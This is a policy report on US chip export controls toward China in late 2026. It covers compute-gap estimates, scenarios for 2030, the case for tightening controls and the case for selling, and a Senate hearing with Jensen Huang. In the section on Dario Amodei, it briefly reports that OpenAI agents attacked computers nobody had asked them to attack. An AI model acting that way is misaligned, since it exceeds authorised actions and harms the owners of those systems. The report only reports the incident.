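The reported lag of six to nine months is much shorter than the gap in compute alone would suggest. At the rate of efficiency gains that Egan estimates, a laboratory with a seventh of its rival's compute would need about 22 months to match the rival's current model, roughly three times the reported lag. A laboratory with a sixteenth would need 32 months.

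One reason is that no laboratory uses its country's whole stock of chips to train one model. DePue estimates that V4-Pro used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, about 0.2% of ChinaTalk's total for China. A Chinese laboratory can use a large share of its chips for its best model, while an American rival with more chips uses many of the extra ones for other work.

A laboratory that follows others also has less to discover, because it can read their published methods, avoid approaches that have failed and train on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. The Institute for Progress considers distillation one of the key reasons for the short lag, though the public evidence suggests that it transfers particular skills better than general knowledge.

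Kyle Chan, who testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2026, estimated that Chinese companies trailed American ones by several months or more. He said that limited compute and capital, as well as government priorities, had led them to concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and uses in the physical world. A ranking of the most capable models reflects little of this work.

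Tests can also make two models look closer than they are. When both answer nearly every question correctly, the test can barely distinguish them. Tests of short tasks can also understate the gap. If one model gets 95% of individual steps right and another gets 90%, they differ by only five points on a test of single steps. But in a job with 20 steps, where any mistake ruins the result, the better model succeeds 36% of the time and the other only 12%.

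### Where more compute makes a difference

A laboratory with seven times as many chips can try roughly seven times as many ideas. The benefit may not appear in a public model for a year, and failed experiments never appear in one, though researchers learn from them what to avoid. Wang also argues that many researchers, including some from China, choose American laboratories partly because they will have more chips to work with.

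Comparisons of public models also leave out models that laboratories have not released. If an American company holds a new model back for three months of safety testing, China's measured lag can shrink by up to three months. The company's engineers can use the model in the meantime, possibly to help build the next one.

The shortage also affects what Chinese companies can offer their users. ByteDance's Doubao still has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues, but their large models are expensive to serve, as DeepSeek's pricing of V4-Pro showed.

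Publishing a model's parameters gets around part of this problem, because anyone with enough chips can then offer the model to customers. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. The Chinese developer does not need to supply the chips, but much of the money may go to the company that does.

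### Two forecasts for 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy and technology, was published on 2 December 2026. It presents two scenarios for the compute gap, defined as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms. A chip that ByteDance rents in Texas therefore counts in both totals.

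In the transactional scenario, President Trump continues to bargain with Beijing, and Chinese firms rent American compute through the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The 2030 result in each scenario depends on how fast China expands its own chip production:

| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
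|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy: gap | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Chinese compute as a share of American | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| Strict policy: gap | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Chinese compute as a share of American | 8% | 6% | 20% |

If American compute is the same in both scenarios, policy and Chinese production matter about equally by 2030. Strong production adds about 14 percentage points to China's share under the strict policy and 13 under the transactional one. Choosing the strict policy over the transactional one takes away about as much. The ratios behind these percentages make Chinese production look much more important under the strict policy, because strong production narrows the gap there from 17 to 5.

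The strict scenario needs very effective enforcement. If the United States had 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of 7 times, those firms would have about 42% less. They would lose 3.7 million of the 8.8 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress forecasts. Ending every rental would remove 2.8 million. Washington would also have to keep out another 900,000 in smuggled or licensed chips, and it would have only about a year to do so, because the chips already in China will stay there.

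The evidence suggests that Chinese production will be weak for the next two years. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that, even on aggressive assumptions, Huawei's output will fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

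The outlook for 2030 is less clear. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by then, leaving the weakness of Huawei's chips as the main limit. It thinks they will still trail Nvidia's by three to four years. ServerNews reported that Huawei has brought forward the release of its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. But strong production, as Rhodium defines it, would give China extra compute equal to about 14% of all the compute installed in the United States. Reaching that level by 2030 from 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028 would take an extraordinary expansion.

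A ratio of installed compute also does not measure how efficiently each side uses its chips or how many it can put in one place. The ratio can shrink without any more chips reaching China, for instance if local opposition slows construction of American data centres. Rhodium Group considers a muddled path between the two scenarios most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

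How much each date matters depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next, stronger generation. Goujon and Reynolds write that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may be getting close. If the first country to reach that point gains a decisive lead, a gap of 12 in 2027 could matter more than anything that happens by 2030. If the effects arrive gradually, China has time to catch up, and the 2030 figures are the better guide.

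### What would have happened without the controls

These measurements do not show how much compute China would have had without US export controls. There would probably have been a gap anyway, because American companies have more money to spend on chips. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* supports this. Countries other than the United States and China had a combined share of only about 10% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, although many of them could buy Nvidia's best chips freely. China had a larger share than that despite the controls.

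The H20 gives a rough idea of how much computing power China may have lost because of the chip limits. Nvidia used about as much silicon in each H20 as in an H100, so it could have made H100s instead. If China had received 1.5 million H100s in place of its H20s, its total computing power would be about 4.1 million H100-equivalents, and the rest of the world would have about four times as much as China instead of six.

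But the substitution would have changed other things too. H100s cost more, so Chinese companies might have bought fewer. They would have had less reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and Huawei would have faced a stronger competitor at home. Chinese engineers might also have worked less hard on efficiency. Some of these changes would have raised China's total and others lowered it, by amounts nobody can observe.

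The controls' effect on models is even harder to isolate. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that controls can at best "slow and disrupt" China's efforts to obtain or make advanced chips. Measuring a delay would require knowing when Chinese laboratories would have reached the same point without the controls.

The effect of the remote-access rule of November 2026 will also be hard to isolate. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, supporters of the controls will credit the rule, but the cause may be that American companies tightened their defences against distillation in 2026, or that Beijing was keeping most H200s out of the country. If the lag stays at six months, critics will say the rule failed, though the lag might have disappeared without it.

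## The end of 2026: the case for tightening controls and the case for selling

Nobody can measure what China's AI industry would look like without the controls, so the argument over them depends largely on forecasts. Rhodium Group traces the main disagreement to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Anthropic and many China hawks think this may be only months away and expect it to give the leader a decisive advantage, so they want to use the American lead in compute before it arrives. Jensen Huang and others who favour selling regard it as another step in ordinary progress, which would leave time for sales to tie Chinese developers to American hardware.

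### Whether compute is what China lacks

Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told senators in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra (2025)). Washington has little control over China's engineers, electricity or data.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's fullest statement of the case for tightening controls, argues that better algorithms cannot make up for a shortage of chips, because researchers need chips to discover them. It estimates that American developers could lead by 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closes the remaining routes around the controls.

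Statements from Chinese developers support the first part of this argument. Goujon and colleagues report that China's leading model builders have repeatedly named compute as a core constraint. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company as saying that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These companies want more chips, so they have a reason to exaggerate, but their complaints contradict Chinese officials who call the controls futile.

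The forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead is more doubtful. After four years of controls, Chinese models trailed by six to nine months. Anthropic blames loopholes and distillation for the short lag, so its forecast assumes that Washington can stop most of both in less than two years, after failing to do so in four. China may also compete by spreading cheap models widely, an approach that Goujon and colleagues think the chip limits encouraged. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, although these targets are vague and hard to measure.

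### Military and cyber uses

Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. This is good evidence that AI has military uses, but weaker evidence for chip controls. DeepSeek publishes its models, and an army needs only a few servers to run one, so controls can't take away models that already exist. They can delay the next model and limit how many copies China can run.

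Anthropic's cyber example is stronger. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the flaws before anyone fixed them. Even a short lead is useful here, because software companies need only enough time to fix their products before attackers have similar tools.

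It is less clear how a lead in models would become general military superiority. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should suddenly matter less. The answer again depends on recursive self-improvement. If AI soon speeds up weapons research and factory design, a lead in models could produce a lead in those areas too, but if this happens slowly, China's manufacturing remains an advantage.

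### Scarce chips and the money from selling them

The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that every H200 sold to China leaves less for American buyers. TSMC cannot package enough AI chips with their memory to meet demand, and all three major HBM makers warned that demand in 2026 exceeded supply. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were reportedly pressing Micron for as much memory as it could deliver, at any price. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong contain as many gigabytes of memory as about 470,000 B200s.

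Huang argues that Chinese revenue pays for American research. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, 13% of its revenue, and spent about $13 billion on research and development worldwide.

The two claims are hard to combine. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a sale to China mostly replaces another sale and adds little money for research. If other buyers don't want the chip, selling it to China adds revenue without taking anything from American companies. The House committee's argument is therefore strong during a shortage and weak afterwards, while the reverse is true of Huang's. Both arguments also depend on which chip Nvidia is selling, because old stock uses no factory capacity.

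*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli et al., 2024), by New York Fed economists and co-authors, examines how export controls affected American suppliers whose Chinese customers were targeted. The suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target, and the study found no evidence that they found replacements at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value altogether, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell.

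That is a real cost, but the study covers many kinds of technology and mostly predates the AI boom. Nvidia alone lost more than four times as much market value in one day when DeepSeek alarmed investors, and it recovered. Boston Consulting Group had forecast in 2020 that a complete ban on sales to China would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue. Washington never imposed a complete ban, and demand for AI chips elsewhere grew enormously. Nvidia's research spending rose from about $7 billion to $13 billion in the two years after the October 2022 rule. The New York Fed study is probably a better guide to the costs for toolmakers, which have few customers as large as China.

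The November 2026 rule created new problems, including for companies with no Chinese customers. According to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators that took on Chinese tenants are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have suspended financing for similar projects.

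### Whether sales keep China dependent

In May 2025 Huang told investors that China already had AI, and that the question was whether its market would "run on American platforms". Chinese engineers who write for Nvidia's CUDA platform would have to redo much of their work to switch to another. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which opposes the sales, provides some evidence for this in its report that most Chinese firms still rely on CUDA, while about a dozen Chinese chipmakers offer alternatives that do not work with one another.

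But Beijing's response when Washington offered chips did not fit Huang's argument. It discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and kept most H200s out of the mainland in 2026, while steering companies towards Chinese chips for inference. Chinese companies wanted more American chips, but the government decided how many they could have. It appears to see dependence as a danger and to allow imports mainly where Chinese chips are weakest. Wei Shaojun, the Chinese industry official who described imports as a way to catch up, added that this would eventually lead to "running alongside or even taking the lead".

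Supporters of selling can answer that Beijing turned the chips down only after Washington had made itself an unreliable supplier. The US government banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, and Howard Lutnick then talked about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. A decade of steady sales might have produced a different response. Nobody can test that now, and a seller that wants to use dependence as leverage has to be willing to interrupt supply, which would also make it unreliable.

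Tan reverses Huang's argument. Chinese firms had less need for licensed H200s while they could rent better chips abroad, so ending the rentals would make a licence more valuable to Beijing and give Washington more to bargain with. This assumes Beijing would accept the H200s, but a Chinese company that loses its rented B200s will at least press its government harder to let the H200s in.

### Whether denial speeds up China's own chips

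Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the restrictions had motivated Chinese competitors and brought them government support.

The government support predates the limits on AI chips by at least five years. The House Select Committee on the CCP points to Beijing's "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 and its national AI strategy of 2017. Beijing has reaffirmed the goal of self-reliance in its last two five-year plans, and in April 2025 the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, again called for AI hardware and software that China fully controls. Beijing seems unlikely to abandon that aim in return for more Nvidia chips.

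Losing a supplier can still speed up the development of a replacement. After American restrictions limited its use of Google's Android in 2019, Huawei developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS. CSIS considers the case instructive but expects chip-design software to be much harder to replace, since HarmonyOS was built on open-source software. China has had even more difficulty with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which it has never been able to buy and still cannot make for commercial production.

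Blocking exports therefore seems to speed up China's switch to domestic products most where Chinese companies are already close to making usable ones. This favours selling China AI chips that compete directly with Huawei's and withholding much better ones.

### Chinese models on American chips

Those who favour selling also point out that Chinese models are spreading around the world despite the controls. Bresnick reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model to customers.

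Goujon and colleagues explain that open-weight models appeal partly because companies can run them on their own computers and nobody can withdraw them. In 2026, Anthropic had to shut off Fable 5, one of its most capable models, days after launch. Someone had found a way around its safeguards, and the resulting export control measures cut off every user. Foreign customers who remember that may choose a slightly weaker Chinese model.

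But outside China, these models run mostly on American chips, because China cannot make enough chips even for its own companies. Nvidia gains from any popular model, so it already profits from their spread without selling a chip to China, and it publishes resources that help customers run them. American developers such as Anthropic gain only from their own models and lose customers as these models spread. This difference explains much of the split within the American industry.

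### Dario Amodei's link between chip controls and slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits agreed among democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the last step as working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

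American laboratories can safely slow AI development only if Chinese ones do not overtake them. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted the objection that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone. He said export controls were his best guess at a solution, but that they might be futile. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its models safe.

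If American laboratories slow down to work on safety, the time they can gain before Chinese laboratories catch up equals the lead they start with. The controls therefore have to secure a lead as long as the safety work requires. Suppose the lead is 12 months, and the Americans halve their speed while the Chinese keep theirs. The Chinese catch up after 24 months. In that time the Americans make 12 months' worth of progress, so they have gained 12 months for safety work. If they slow down by only a quarter, the Chinese take 48 months to catch up, but the Americans still gain just 12 months.

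In his September essay, Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. The American lead in late 2026, six to nine months, is shorter than that. A slowdown of one to two years would use up even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Controls alone are therefore unlikely to give American laboratories enough time for the slowdown that Amodei wants, and China would have to slow down as well. However, Chinese laboratories would probably slow down somewhat if the American ones did, because they copy American methods and train on American models' answers.

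China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, saw a contradiction in Amodei accepting the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

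American critics have raised the conflict of interest too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed new rules for everyone. Anthropic does give up some business for its position, since it refuses customers majority-owned by Chinese companies anywhere in the world. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but a government should want other evidence before acting on it.

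The same reasoning appears in China. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who expects AI to match his work within a year. Liu carries on because he thinks other companies would build such models anyway: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He does not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share the best AI cheaply with everyone. If Chinese engineers believe that the United States means to stay ahead permanently, an American promise to slow down gives them little reason to do the same.

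Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should use the threat of throttling trade to obtain limits that bind both countries. Salib would use restrictions as a bargaining tool, whereas Amodei would keep the controls in place during the talks. Salib's plan gives Beijing a better reason to agree, because Beijing gains nothing by slowing down if the controls stay the same whatever it does. But if a deal involved supplying more chips and then collapsed, Washington could not get the chips back. Both plans also need a way to check what laboratories are training, which no one has yet built.

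### Retaliation and China's response to the November rule

China showed with its rare earth controls of October 2025 that it could impose serious costs within days of a new American rule. Goujon and colleagues think it could also disrupt American production of robots and autonomous vehicles by withholding magnets, batteries and raw materials.

Beijing objected to the remote-access rule on 17 November, the day after its release. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", and said it interfered with China's trade with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It promised countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way", Global Times' *China strongly opposes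 US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported.

Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, noted that Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, which gave Beijing a reason to wait. Beijing could also respond later by simply letting its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony return when the suspension ends on 27 January 2027, three weeks before existing data centres need licences under the American rule.

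Escalation might also end talks about AI risk, though the chip controls have not stopped them so far. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it announced during Xi's visit in September. But a hotline commits each side to very little, and both governments would find limits on training much harder to accept. Anthropic believes such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. A large lead would give Beijing more reason to want limits, but also more reason to suspect that they are meant to keep it behind.

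### The House committee's programme

*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, the 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, makes the case for tightening controls and lists laws that would do so. It argues that China could not have a competitive AI industry without foreign chipmaking machines, memory, rented chips and the abilities of American models. The first half of the report covers what China obtains legally, and the second covers smuggling, evasion and distillation. The committee uses "steal" loosely, since some of the conduct in the second half may be legal.

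By 9 December much of the programme was close to becoming law or had partly taken effect through BIS rules:

| Recommendation | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act: congressional oversight of chip sales | in the text of the defence bill |
| MATCH Act: countrywide controls on key chipmaking machines | in the text of the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act: location checks | in the text of the defence bill |
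| Remote Access Security Act | passed by the House only; BIS has restricted data centres abroad, but not in the United States |
| End the foundry rule's exceptions for smaller chips | BIS narrowed them in November |
| SCALE Act: limits tied to China's own production | not among the chip bills in the defence bill |
| STOP Shells Act: action against diversion | not among the chip bills in the defence bill |

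The SCALE Act would adjust export limits to match what Chinese companies can make in quantity, so China could not import an advanced American chip until it had a comparable one of its own. Nvidia could then compete for Huawei's customers without giving China an ability it lacked. But officials would need reliable estimates of Chinese production, and published estimates of Huawei's 2026 output differ by a factor of two or more. Beijing could also refuse the chips, as it has refused most H200s.

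Some people who favour controls doubt that BIS can enforce them. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that checks on hardware alone already strain the bureau. Supporters of selling argue that if weak enforcement lets the chips reach China anyway, Washington might as well license them and collect its share. But legal sales have not ended the black market, because Beijing now blocks chips that Washington allows. Rhodium Group concludes that even to bargain with Beijing, Washington must first stop smuggling and unregulated rentals, since China won't make concessions for something it can get without a deal.

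### The Senate hearing of 3 December

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang for about three hours. Two days earlier, House members had questioned him for more than 11 hours behind closed doors, according to Mollman and Feldman. The case for selling depends partly on Nvidia knowing its customers, and the hearing weakened that part of the case.

Huang admitted that smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips to China, but said the company followed the export rules and could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain. He also gave new details about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that has denied wrongdoing. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he first learned of the government's investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to check some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia stopped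 selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation. Investigators will want to know when Megaspeed resisted the checks and what Nvidia shipped afterwards.

Senators of both parties were hostile to Huang. The chairman, Tim Scott, told him he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew". Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China, according to the transcript Hendrix published. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that other lawmakers also accused him of lying about those sales. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, said she could not tell whether she was seeing "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Pete Ricketts, a Republican, wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board.

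Huang also disclosed that President Trump had called him twice during his 11 days out of the job. Mollman and Feldman reported that Vice President JD Vance had offered to let administration officials reassure the board about his return. These contacts show how closely the White House was involved with a company its own departments were investigating, but they don't show that it favoured Nvidia in any licensing decision.

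### Who stands where in December 2026

The administration is divided. According to Rhodium Group, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for action against Megaspeed while the Commerce Department delayed putting it on the Entity List. The Treasury also helped write the November rule. Bessent has led trade talks with China, so he may value new controls partly as leverage in those talks. Commerce approved the H200 sales and defends them, but its secretary, Howard Lutnick, now faces a possible subpoena, and other departments have taken over part of its work.

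David Sacks and Elon Musk, whom Rhodium Group counts among Trump's technology advisers, have questioned the claim that the former Megaspeed executive was a spy. Sacks suggested that Huang's support for open-source AI partly motivated the accusations, and presented his departure as a victory for Anthropic's allies. Huang's return was a success for their side, but the November rule remained in force.

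Congress does not split along party lines over whether to tighten controls or sell. Scott told the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Warren agrees about China but also wants to limit AI development at home, and promised to fight for that in the new Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which puts her in line to chair the committee.

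Nvidia is the most important company arguing for selling chips to China, and Anthropic is the most active in arguing for tighter controls. OpenAI's position is less clear. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said his instinct was that export controls would not work, because China could build its own factories or find other workarounds. Since then OpenAI has asked Congress for help against distillation. Karpf noted that Altman also responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, though that does not mean he endorses everything it says about chips.

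The cloud companies want scarce chips for themselves, but they also want to serve customers everywhere. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. But Microsoft and Oracle had objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited where they could build data centres. Oracle has the most to lose if Congress extends the remote-access limits to the United States, since it reportedly rents chips there to ByteDance.
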